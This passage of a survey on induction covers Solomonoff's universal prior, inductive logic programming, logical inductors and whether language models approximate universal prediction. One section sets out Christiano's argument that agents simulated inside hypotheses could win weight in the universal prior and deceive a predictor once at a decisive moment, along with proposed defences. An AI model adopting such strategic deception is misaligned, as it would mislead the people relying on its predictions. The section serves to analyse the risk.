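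This is a sensible way to build a predictor, but it gives up the idea that everybody should share one prior. Testing approximations on data does not answer Hume either. Solomonoff writes in a 1997 abstract, included in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, that the main question about these methods is "Do they work?" But a good record shows only that a method has worked so far, and expecting it to keep working is another induction.

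### Does simplicity lead to truth?

The convergence theorem can look like a proof of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg's article of 2016 sets out the argument:

1. Solomonoff's predictors favour simplicity, in the sense of short programs.
2. They are reliable in essentially every case.
3. Therefore, predictors that favour simplicity are reliable.

Sterkenburg restates both premises using a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter. They proved that the predictors obtained from all universal machines are exactly the Bayesian mixtures over Levin's class of hypotheses, with every weight positive and lower semicomputable. The first premise then means that these predictors are built on the assumption that the source is in Levin's class. In the second, "essentially every case" means every case where the source is in that class. The conclusion is only that predictors built on an assumption about the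 source are reliable if that assumption is true. This holds for any Bayesian mixture over a list of hypotheses, whether or not it favours simple ones.

The proof of convergence uses only the fact that the true hypothesis has a positive weight. If we swap the weights of a 10-bit hypothesis and a 1,000-bit one, the predictor still converges when either is true. The bound on its total log loss rises from 10 bits to 1,000 if the simpler hypothesis is true, and falls from 1,000 to 10 if the other is. The theorem does not show that the simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true.

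Any prior over an infinite list of hypotheses must favour simplicity in one sense. The weights add up to at most 1, so no more than 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,000 or above. Only finitely many hypotheses have short programs, so almost all the others must have tiny weights. But this doesn't determine which hypotheses get the large weights, and a suitable choice of machine can give any particular hypothesis a short program.

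Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter makes a similar criticism of the advice that practical methods should approximate the universal prior. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limits on running time. The advice therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone argues for a particular machine, which in effect means arguing for a particular bias.

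### Sources outside the list

The convergence theorem assumes that the source is computable, and nobody knows whether the world is. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the universal prior also does well with many uncomputable sources. For example, a coin's probability of heads may be a number whose digits no program can print, but computable probabilities can approximate it as closely as one likes.

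They also have a more general answer, which holds for every sequence, whatever produced it. The total log loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most about the length in bits of the computable predictor's shortest program. If a predictor with a 100-bit program does well, Solomonoff's does almost as well. Sterkenburg suggested in 2016 that this is the most interesting way to read the theory. Computability would then be a limit on the methods people can design, rather than an assumption about nature. But in 2026 he added that Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, so it is not one of those methods.

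Prediction is harder when the predictor is part of the world it predicts. If a machine published Solomonoff's predictions and investors read them before trading, the market would depend on something uncomputable, so in general no hypothesis on the list would describe it exactly. In the worst case, each bit is the opposite of the one predicted, as in Putnam's construction. The predictor then never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss over n bits is at least n.

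The general answer still applies to this case. A computable predictor with a 100-bit program can beat Solomonoff's by at most about 100 bits, so its log loss is at least about n − 100, hardly better than tossing a coin. Every computable predictor fails in such a world, as Solomonoff's does.

This defence is not available to a real machine, whose predictor is computable. A world that does the opposite of its predictions is computable too, and another predictor may find that world easy. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is just 010101…

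In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor proposed a version of Solomonoff induction for predictors that are part of the world they predict. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the behaviour of other programs, including those that consult the same oracle. If either definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. The hypotheses can therefore include worlds that contain the predictor, but no computer can implement such an oracle.

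### Agents inside a hypothesis

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings inside some of the hypotheses might manipulate the universal prior. A short program can simulate a universe with simple laws, and intelligent life might develop in some of these universes. Their inhabitants might work out that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior, and that their own universe is among the hypotheses. They could then make their universe's output match the data that an important predictor receives, and later change that output so that the predictor's users act as the inhabitants wish.

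Their hypothesis would matter only if it had enough weight. The correct hypothesis has to describe the laws of our universe and where in it the data come from, such as one particular camera. Suppose, for illustration, that the laws take 500 bits and the camera's location 300, which gives this hypothesis a weight of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰. The other universe may have laws that also take 500 bits and a place for output that takes only 50. If its inhabitants imitate only data streams that affect important decisions, another 200 bits might be enough to pick out the right one. Their hypothesis would then have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵ times that of the correct one.

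The convergence theorem limits the damage. The true hypothesis is still included, so the total error over all time has a finite bound, and every false prediction reduces the weight of the hypotheses that made it. But the theorem does not restrict when errors occur, so the inhabitants could predict correctly for years and deceive the predictor only once, when a great deal depends on the answer.

A running-time penalty, as in the speed prior, would heavily penalise a program that simulates a universe whose inhabitants model ours. It would also penalise the hypothesis that simulates our universe directly, so a cruder model might get more weight than either. Another defence is to choose a machine on which our physics and the camera's location have short descriptions, much as Solomonoff recommended for prior knowledge in general.

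The argument remains speculative. Nobody can compute the program lengths it compares, and they differ from one machine to another. Nobody can use the universal prior exactly either, so in practice the argument matters only for an approximation powerful enough to include such hypotheses.

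## 1970–2020: learning logical rules and assigning probabilities to unproved statements

Inductive logic programming is a narrower kind of induction than Solomonoff's. A program searches for logical rules within a limited vocabulary, and a prover tests each rule against examples. Rules that pass can serve as premises for further deduction. Other researchers have asked how strongly a reasoner should believe a statement before its prover has proved or refuted it.

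### Learning the grandparent rule from examples

In the earlier proof that Ann is a grandparent of Carl, people supplied the general rule about grandparents. Suppose that a program has to find this rule itself, from the following information:

- **Background facts:** Ann is a parent of Bob, Bob of Carl, Dan of Eve, and Eve of Finn.
- **Positive examples:** Ann is a grandparent of Carl, and Dan is a grandparent of Finn.
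- **Negative examples:** It is false that Ann is a grandparent of Bob, and false that Ann is a grandparent of Finn.

Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, define the most common version of the task as finding rules that, together with the background facts, imply every positive example and no negative one. A prover can test any candidate by working out which examples follow from it:

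| x is a grandparent of z if … | True statements that follow | False statements that follow |
|---|---|---|
| (no condition) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| x is a parent of z | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| x is a parent of some y | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| x is a parent of some y, and some w is a parent of z | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| x is a parent of some y, and y is a parent of z | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Only the last rule passes, but each failure eliminates other candidates. The rule "x is a parent of z" misses a positive example, and adding conditions can only make it miss more, so the program can skip every rule that extends it. If a single rule implies a false statement, removing conditions cannot fix it.

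The prover checks only that a rule fits the examples. Ann and Dan each have one child in these facts, so a rule with the extra condition "x has only one child" would fit equally well, but it would fail for grandparents with more than one child.

### Plotkin's least general generalisation

In the early 1970s Gordon Plotkin showed how to compute a rule directly from examples. His method, the dual of unification, finds the least general generalisation of two expressions, which is the most specific expression that has both as instances. It puts a variable wherever the two expressions differ, and uses the same variable each time the same pair of terms comes up.

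To apply this to the grandparent problem, a program first writes each positive example as a rule with the relevant facts as its conditions (read the arrow as "if"):

- Grandparent(ann, carl) ← Parent(ann, bob), Parent(bob, carl)
- Grandparent(dan, finn) ← Parent(dan, eve), Parent(eve, finn)

It then generalises every pair of statements that have the same predicate:

| From the first rule | From the second rule | Generalisation |
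|---|---|---|
| Grandparent(ann, carl) | Grandparent(dan, finn) | Grandparent(x, z) |
| Parent(ann, bob) | Parent(dan, eve) | Parent(x, y) |
| Parent(bob, carl) | Parent(eve, finn) | Parent(y, z) |
| Parent(ann, bob) | Parent(eve, finn) | Parent(u, v) |
| Parent(bob, carl) | Parent(dan, eve) | Parent(s, t) |

The variable y replaces the pair Bob and Eve in both places, which links the two conditions. The last two lines require only that somebody is a parent of somebody. The other conditions already guarantee this, so the program deletes those two lines, leaving the grandparent rule.

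Because the result is as specific as possible, it keeps every detail the examples share, even by coincidence. If the facts also recorded that Ann and Dan both live in York, the rule would apply only to grandparents in York until an example from elsewhere removed that condition. The rules can also become very long, because two examples with 100 Parent facts each produce 10,000 pairs, and a third raises the number to a million.

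### Tracing errors and running resolution backwards

When a theory has several rules, a false conclusion does not show which rule is wrong. Ehud Shapiro's Model Inference System, from the early 1980s, found the faulty rule by going through the proof and questioning the user. Suppose the program has the correct grandparent rule but also a rule that x is a parent of y if x is older than y and lives with y. It concludes that Ann is a parent of Eve, and therefore a grandparent of Finn. When the user rejects this conclusion, the program asks whether Ann is a parent of Eve. The user says no, but confirms that Ann is older than Eve and lives with her. The parent rule therefore has true conditions and a false conclusion, so the program keeps the grandparent rule, drops the parent rule and tries more specific versions of it.

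In 1988 Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine proposed inverse resolution, which starts with the conclusion of a resolution step and one of its two clauses, and constructs a second clause that would have produced that conclusion. Starting from the statement that Ann is a grandparent of Carl, two backward steps are enough:

| Conclusion to explain | Known fact | Clause that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
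| Grandparent(ann, carl) | Parent(bob, carl) | Grandparent(ann, z) ∨ ¬Parent(bob, z) |
| Grandparent(ann, z) ∨ ¬Parent(bob, z) | Parent(ann, bob) | Grandparent(x, z) ∨ ¬Parent(x, y) ∨ ¬Parent(y, z) |

The last clause is the grandparent rule as it appeared in the resolution proof. Each backward step is a guess, because many clauses could have led to the same conclusion. The first step could also have produced Grandparent(ann, z) ∨ ¬Parent(y, z), which makes Ann a grandparent of everyone who has a parent. A prover can refute this candidate because it implies that Ann is a grandparent of Bob.

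Muggleton named the field inductive logic programming in 1991, and his system Progol (1995) made the search for rules more orderly. Progol takes one positive example, builds the most specific rule that explains it, and considers only generalisations of that rule. After choosing the best one, it removes all the positive examples that this rule explains and repeats the process with one of the remaining positive examples.

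### Drugs and yeast genes

People can read the rules that such systems produce, which has made them attractive to scientists. In 1992 Ross King and colleagues used the system Golem, which generalises pairs of examples by Plotkin's method, to compare drugs that differ in the chemical groups attached at three positions. Cropper and Dumančić quote one of its rules. Drug A is more active than drug B if all of these conditions hold:

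- B has no added groups at positions 4 and 5.
- B's group at position 3 has a flexibility above 6.
- A's group at position 3 is less flexible than B's, has a polarisability of 1 and is not a hydrogen donor.

A chemist can compare each condition with what is known about the molecules, which is difficult with the numerical weights of a neural network.

King's group later built the Robot Scientist, which also carries out experiments. Its background knowledge is a logical model of how yeast genes, enzymes and chemicals are connected. The program proposes which gene is responsible for a step, deduces whether yeast without that gene should grow on a given mixture of nutrients, and has a laboratory robot test the prediction. In 2004 the group reported that the program's choice of experiments cost about a third as much as always picking the cheapest one, and about a hundredth as much as picking at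 random. Cropper and Dumančić say that in later work on yeast, the Robot Scientist became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge independently.

### Metagol and Popper

Metagol, which Muggleton and colleagues published in 2015, learns rules in the course of proving the positive examples. Where the known facts are not enough for a proof, Metagol may assume a new rule, as long as it fits one of the patterns that the user has supplied. One such pattern is the chain:

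P(x, z) ← Q(x, y), R(y, z)

Here P, Q and R can be any relations. Suppose that the background facts mention only mothers and fathers, and that one example is "Ann is a grandparent of Amelia". Metagol matches this with the left side of the chain and looks for relations that complete the proof. Ann is the mother of Amy, and Amy is the mother of Amelia, so it can assume that a mother's mother is a grandparent. Other examples would lead to three more rules, for the other combinations of mothers and fathers. But Metagol tries programs with fewer rules first, and finds one with three:

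- Grandparent(x, z) ← New(x, y), New(y, z)
- New(x, y) ← Mother(x, y)
- New(x, y) ← Father(x, y)

The invented relation "New" means "parent", a concept that nobody gave the program. Inverse resolution could also invent relations, but most early attempts failed. Metagol can also learn recursive rules, which refer to the relation they define. With recursion, two rules can state which towns are reachable by road from a given town, however many roads the trip takes. A system without recursion needs a separate rule for every number of roads.

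Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel named their 2021 system Popper, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses. The system proposes a complete program, tests it and turns each failure into a constraint on later proposals. It excludes all more general programs if the program implies a false example, and all more specific programs if the program misses a true one. Cropper and Dumančić compare 17 systems on five abilities: tolerating noise, finding the best program, handling infinite domains, learning recursive rules and inventing relations. Only Popper has all five, although Cropper is not a neutral judge because he helped develop it.

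### Noise, search and vocabulary

A system that requires a rule to fit every example can reject the correct rule because of a single wrong label. Solomonoff's 1956 machine had this weakness, and so does the basic version of Metagol. Many other systems accept rules that don't fit every example. Aleph, a widely used successor to Progol, scores a rule by the number of positive examples it implies minus the number of negative ones, so one wrong label among a hundred makes little difference. Errors in the background facts are harder to handle because most systems assume that these facts are all correct. This assumption makes it difficult to learn from images or speech.

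The search also grows quickly. With ten relations, there are 100 ways to fill in Q and R in the chain pattern, and a million ways to fill in three chains. With 100 relations, these numbers rise to 10,000 and 10¹².

The user therefore has to choose a vocabulary that is small enough to search but contains what the rule needs. If the facts include no relation for parent, mother or father, the system cannot find the grandparent rule. Irrelevant relations also make learning worse. Cropper and Dumančić consider this trade-off one of the main obstacles to wider use of these systems. They also note that without any background knowledge, learning programs from examples becomes equivalent to universal induction, which is impractical. The trade-off partly explains the later interest in having language models write rules as programs.

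### Logical omniscience

Inductive logic programming relies on a prover to work out what follows from a rule, but the prover may take too long. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer programmed to determine whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Someone who knows the program may still be unsure what it will print, and would need to calculate rather than observe the world to find out.

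Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a theorem, so every statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", implies it. The reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation. In the same way, every theorem has probability 1 from the start, however long its shortest proof is. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

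In 1964 Haim Gaifman worked out which probabilities a reasoner with unlimited time could give to the statements of first-order logic. Theorems get probability 1 and contradictions 0. If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Gaifman also wanted the reasoner to approach certainty about a general law as it checks all the cases. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can satisfy this last condition and also approach probabilities that obey the other rules.

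Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that a reasoner with limited time needs to respect an implication only after proving it. This is more realistic, but it gives no guidance on what to believe before then. A person who was 99% sure, for no reason, that the digit is a 7 would break no rule until they found a proof.

### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives the statement a probability of 70% must be willing to buy or sell shares at 70 cents.

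Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had used bets of this kind to justify the laws of probability. They showed that a clever bookmaker can win money with certainty from anyone whose odds violate those laws. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem that the reasoner has not yet proved can do the same, so avoiding every certain loss would again require logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the requirement by limiting the bookmaker's computing time. Their market has three parts:

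- **A prover.** It publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain everything that has a proof of at most n characters from the standard axioms of arithmetic.
- **Prices.** Every day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each statement.
- **Traders.** A trader is a program that places orders each day, depending on the prices so far. On day n it may compute for a number of steps that is polynomial in n.

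Suppose the price of a share in "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. Every share it holds is now worth $1, and it gains another 50 cents with each day's purchase. This trader exploits the market, meaning it can gain without limit while risking only a bounded amount.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose a trader pays $5 for ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten shares in B at 30 cents, and the prover then publishes "A or B". At least one must be true, so the shares are worth at least $10, even if neither A nor B has a proof. Exploitation is therefore defined using the value of a trader's shares under every combination of true and false that the published theorems still allow.

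The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

Such prices have to anticipate orders that themselves depend on the prices. If a trader bought a share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold one otherwise, it would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices. Then, between a price at which the trader buys and a price at which it sells, there must be one at which it does neither.

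For several statements at once, they use a function that adjusts each price by the number of shares the trader wants:

new price = old price + shares the trader would buy at the old prices

Sales count as negative purchases, and the function keeps the result between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function of this kind always leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it cannot profit no matter which statements turn out to be true. For example, if a trader buys 0.6 − p shares at price p, the unchanged price is 60 cents, and the trader buys nothing. If it always buys one share, the unchanged price is $1.

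A program can find fractions close enough to these prices that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and so at most $1 over all days.

This stops one trader from exploiting the market, but the criterion requires that no efficient trader can. The construction therefore gives each trader a budget and combines them into one large trader, adding more of them every day. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large trader would too, which is impossible because it can never gain more than $1. Garrabrant and colleagues thus proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every computable prover.

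### What a logical inductor learns

Many other results follow from the criterion, usually because a trader could profit if they were false. For example, every price must approach a limit. If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents each time. These limits also obey Gaifman's rules for theorems, contradictions and statements that exclude each other.

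A logical inductor can also recognise patterns in theorems before the prover reaches them. Suppose a slow program f always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove this in general. Each case can be proved by running f, though this may take years. But the statements "f(1) is 0, 1 or 2", "f(2) is 0, 1 or 2" and so on are quick to write down. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs take. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying one of these statements for less than, say, 90 cents, waiting for its proof and repeating. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the others.

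If no efficient method predicts distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large n, until the prover works out the digit. The prices are also calibrated in a limited sense on any list of statements that a program can write down quickly and the prover can eventually settle. If the share of true statements among those that cost about 80 cents when their turn comes approaches a limit, that limit is about 80%.

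The share of true statements need not approach a limit. Suppose that the statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and that an unpredictable digit determines whether each block is entirely true or entirely false. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each statement before its block is settled, but the share keeps swinging widely as new blocks are added.

### Comparison with the universal prior

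Garrabrant and colleagues describe their method as a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty. To compare it with Solomonoff induction, they add new statements b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, about which the axioms imply nothing, and let bₙ mean that the nth bit of some sequence is 1. The limiting prices then give a probability to every string of bits. This probability is always at least a fixed fraction of the universal prior's, so the limiting prices also give weight to every computable pattern.

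The reverse is not true, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. The limiting prices give a positive probability to sequences that encode a complete and consistent set of answers to all questions of arithmetic, while the universal prior gives them none.

The limiting prices, like Solomonoff's predictions, are not computable. But the prices on any particular day are computable, so Putnam's diagonal argument applies to them. Consider the statement "the price of this statement on day n is below 50 cents". It is true exactly when its price that day implies that it is probably false. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price approaches 50 cents as n grows, so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. The logical inductor does no better than a coin toss on these statements, but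 it avoids being confidently wrong.

### Unproved speed and later work

Nearly all these guarantees hold only in the limit. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor, so the criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day. The known bounds on how fast the prices improve are poor. The algorithm uses its computing time inefficiently and has no way to concentrate on the statements that matter for a decision. Its designers call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In the 2017 paper they add that its belief updates are not very transparent.

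A logical inductor also fails Gaifman's condition on general laws. One example is the claim that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction, which, if true, cannot be proved from those axioms. A logical inductor comes to assign a high probability to there being no contradiction in proofs of up to n characters, or 2ⁿ, or any other length that a program can compute from n. But its probability that there is no contradiction at all stays below 1, even in the limit.

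In *On Learning to Prove*, Huang (2019) wanted to use beliefs about unproved statements to guide a prover. His method lists every description of a world that a first-order language can express up to a certain level of detail, and gives each a probability. Some descriptions contain hidden contradictions, and the reasoner lowers their probability to zero as it finds the contradictions. Two logically equivalent statements can therefore have different probabilities until the reasoner has found enough of them.

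The list is far too long to use. With "less than" as the only relation and two individuals considered at a time, an individual can be less than itself or not, and another individual can relate to it in eight ways. Each of those eight may or may not occur, which gives 2 × 2⁸ = 512 kinds of individual. Each kind may or may not exist, so there are 2⁵¹² kinds of world, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Huang suggested saving memory by treating similar possibilities as the same, though this would make the prover incomplete. He also designed a game in which a program could improve its beliefs by playing against itself, as programs have done for chess and Go, but left building and testing it to others.

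## 2021–2026: neural networks compared with universal induction, and their errors in deduction

Huang's list of possible worlds and Solomonoff's list of programs are both far too long to work through. A neural network computes predictions from millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, instead of listing hypotheses. Training changes the weights until the predictions fit the examples. A large language model is a network trained mainly to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Solomonoff had also reduced induction to predicting the next symbol, so researchers have asked whether this training produces something like his predictor. Others have tested how well these models deduce.

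### Prediction as compression

Training lowers a model's log loss, which, added up over a whole text, is also the length in bits of a code for that text. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns predictions into such a code by narrowing an interval. For example, a model might give the letter A a probability of 1/2, and give B a probability of 1/4 after A. To encode "AB", the sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, keeps the half assigned to A, and then keeps the quarter of that half assigned to B. This might leave the interval from 1/8 to 1/4, which contains exactly the numbers whose binary digits begin 0.001. The digits 001 therefore stand for "AB", and a receiver with the same model can retrace the steps to decode them. A text with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so doubling its probability shortens the code by about one bit.

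Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used this method with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, grey-scale image patches and recorded speech. Chinchilla and a small network trained only on Wikipedia worked on separate pieces of 2,048 bytes, while the ordinary compressors received each gigabyte whole. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

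| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, for any file | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG, for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, for sound | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small network trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. Chinchilla was trained on text, including Wikipedia, so its results on images and speech are more surprising than its result on text. It had to find the patterns in the images and speech within each 2,048-byte piece. The small network more than doubled the size of the same files, so training on text alone does not explain Chinchilla's success.

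These figures exclude the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, which brings the total to about 14,000% of the original one gigabyte. Minimum description length counts the theory as well as the encoded data, so by that standard Chinchilla is a very bad theory of this data. Delétang and colleagues estimate that such a model could reduce the total size only for datasets of terabytes or more.

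### Networks trained on random programs

A predictor that compresses well may still not resemble Solomonoff's. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) pursued that resemblance more directly, by training networks on the outputs of random programs. The earlier toy machine shows why this might work. On it, 65 of every 512 random input tapes produce ten zeros, and 64 of those 65 continue with another zero. A network trained on many such outputs gets the lowest log loss by giving another zero a probability of 64/65, which is Solomonoff's prediction. Short programs come up more often in random input, so the network does not need to measure any program's length.

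Each random program used a language with seven instructions, ran for up to 1,000 steps, and printed at most 256 symbols. Training used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences. The researchers also proved that the random input need not come from a fair coin, because under mild conditions another way of choosing programs gives the universal prior of some other universal machine. This allowed them to choose programs in a way that produced interesting ones 137 times as often.

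"Learning Universal Predictors" (2024) compared five kinds of neural network, each in three sizes. They included the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and the LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a memory. Larger networks generally predicted better. On sequences from random context trees, where context tree weighting is the best possible predictor, the largest Transformer matched it.

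Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for the random programs, so the researchers calculated an upper limit on the ideal log loss from a shortened version of the program behind each sequence. Every network did better than this limit without seeing the programs. But the limit is loose, because it counts only one program for each sequence, while Solomonoff's prior adds up every program that produces it. Beating the limit therefore does not show how close the networks came to the ideal.

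Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. However, they did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length they had trained on. The total error of Solomonoff induction stays within a fixed bound however long the sequence, so the Transformers had not learned a method with that guarantee.

### The cost of imperfect training

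A network reproduces the ideal predictions only if its training reaches the lowest possible log loss, and in practice it falls short. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out in October 2026 how much this matters. Let η be the number of bits by which a network's total log loss exceeds the ideal on an average sequence from the training distribution. For a source whose weight in that distribution is w, they proved:

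total expected squared error ≤ 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The bound for the ideal predictor has no second term, and that term can be very large. If w is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and η is only 0.01 bits, the bound is about 11,500, compared with 14 for the ideal predictor.

No proof could make this bound much smaller, as one can see by damaging an ideal predictor on purpose:

1. Choose a source that always prints the same sequence, and a beginning of that sequence that has probability 2⁻²⁰ in the training distribution.
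2. Replace the next 10,485 predictions after that beginning with 1/2.
3. Each replacement costs at most one bit on average when it applies, but it applies to only one training sequence in a million. The average log loss therefore rises by at most 0.01 bits.
4. If the source is the one from step 1, all the replacements apply. Each adds 1/2 to the squared error, which comes to more than 5,000.

Li and Teng proved that, under the universal prior, imperfect training can add this much error for infinitely many computable sources. But when sources are averaged by weight, it adds at most η × ln 2 to the squared error, or 0.007 in this example. An error of 5,000 on a source with a weight of one in a million adds only 0.005 to that average. A model can therefore do very well on a benchmark that averages over many tasks and still fail completely on a rare one.

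Another theorem covers the cases in between. If a family of tasks makes up 1% of the training distribution and η is again 0.01, the average error on that family exceeds the error of an ideal predictor for the family by at most 8.9. If the share rises to 10% and training comes equally close to its new ideal, the limit falls to 3.2. This is a reason to add examples of important but rare tasks.

The choice of universal machine also matters more for a learned predictor than for Solomonoff's exact one. Switching to a machine that needs a 10-bit interpreter adds about 10 bits to the exact predictor's bound on log loss, but it can multiply η in the learned predictor's bound by as much as 4¹⁰, or about a million. These results are theorems without accompanying experiments, and nobody knows the values of η and w for a real language model.

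### Does ordinary training approximate the universal prior?

Grau-Moya and colleagues chose training data that already favoured short programs. In May 2025 Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, made a stronger claim, that ordinary training on text also approximates the universal prior. For any text x, they construct programs with three parts: the arithmetic code for x, the number of steps needed to decode it, and a random seed for continuing the text. The model's weights are part of the universal machine, so they do not add to the length of these programs. Adding up 2 to the minus length over all seeds gives a computable quantity, here called S(x), and the argument has two parts:

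- S(x) is never greater than the universal prior M(x), because M(x) includes all these programs and many others. Lowering the model's log loss on x shortens the arithmetic code and so raises S(x).
- Predictions computed from S, after rescaling to add up to 1, are approximately the language model's own predictions.

Wan and Mei's conclusion that S approaches M as the loss falls does not follow, because a quantity can rise without getting close to its upper limit. For a given model, S becomes an ever smaller fraction of M as the text gets longer. The programs have to encode the lengths of the text and its code, which takes more and more bits, while M is always at least a fixed fraction of the probability the model assigns to the text. The predictions of S and M could still agree, but that requires a separate assumption.

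The construction also works for any computable predictor. The same steps would make Laplace's rule an approximation to Solomonoff induction, although the rule can't detect that the bits in 010101… alternate. Sterkenburg's objection applies here too, since any computable predictor looks universal if one builds it into the machine.

Their experiments do not test this claim. They put ten worked examples in a model's prompt, choosing either those on which the model was least confident of the right answer or those on which it was most confident. The low-confidence examples gave higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 13 percentage points. This result is useful, but one would expect it under any theory in which difficult examples are more informative.

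Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reply that low log loss does not imply a preference for short programs. If data come from a distribution P and a model predicts with Q, then:

average log loss = entropy of P + relative entropy of P and Q

Training can change only the last term, which is zero when Q equals P. With unlimited data and a network that can represent any distribution, perfect training therefore reproduces the training distribution. If every run of ten zeros in the training data continued with ones, the best predictor would predict ones, even on a machine where the program for all zeros is shorter. Training on the outputs of random programs leads to Solomonoff's predictions because shorter programs are more likely to be sampled.

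This proof does not rule out that a language model has learned something like Solomonoff induction, as Zenil and colleagues acknowledge. They describe their argument as refining Wan and Mei's construction, not contradicting it. To test trained models, they gave 26 language models sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and compared the predictions with those of a simple rule that, much like Laplace's, only counts how often each digit has appeared. A Bayesian mixture that gives this rule a weight of 10% has a total log loss at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, higher than the rule's. After 24 digits of each model's worst sequence, the best model's loss was 4.5 bits higher than the rule's, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

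The 10% weight is arbitrary, and Solomonoff's theorem allows a gap of any fixed number of bits, so a better test is whether the gap stops growing. Over 256 digits, it settled at 7 to 13 bits for the three models closest to the limit, as it would for a mixture that gave the rule a smaller weight. For three others it kept growing, which is evidence against a Solomonoff-style guarantee on this task. But the method uses only the probabilities of the three digits and rescales them, which in one case discarded up to 83% of the model's probability. Adding a space after each digit also greatly changed some related measurements.

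The researchers also tested whether the models' predictions could be a mixture over a list of 177,591 simple programs, and rejected this in 80 of 91 tests. Solomonoff's predictor would fail this test too, because it gives weight to programs not on the list.

In a smaller experiment, predictors saw the first 16 bits of a sequence and had to continue it for 64 more. A small Transformer got 54% right, but it was trained only on those 16 bits, so it is a poor stand-in for a large language model. Averaging over all the programs on a prepared list that fitted the 16 bits gave 75%, but giving shorter programs more weight lowered this to 65%.

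Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Young points out that Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence and has no separate training stage, so at most it describes what a trained model does with its prompt. A Transformer processes the prompt with an operation called attention, which takes weighted averages of information from earlier tokens. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) shows that these averages can be Bayesian under certain assumptions about where the information comes from. Even then, the network predicts well only if the averages keep the relevant information and the network's final stage uses it correctly. It is an open question whether trained models meet these conditions.

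### A preference for simple functions

Real training data are finite, so many functions fit them equally well, and the network's bias determines which one it learns. For example, seven yes-or-no inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions that answer yes or no to each combination. Networks with random weights often compute simple functions, such as "always no", which would almost never happen if all the functions were equally likely.

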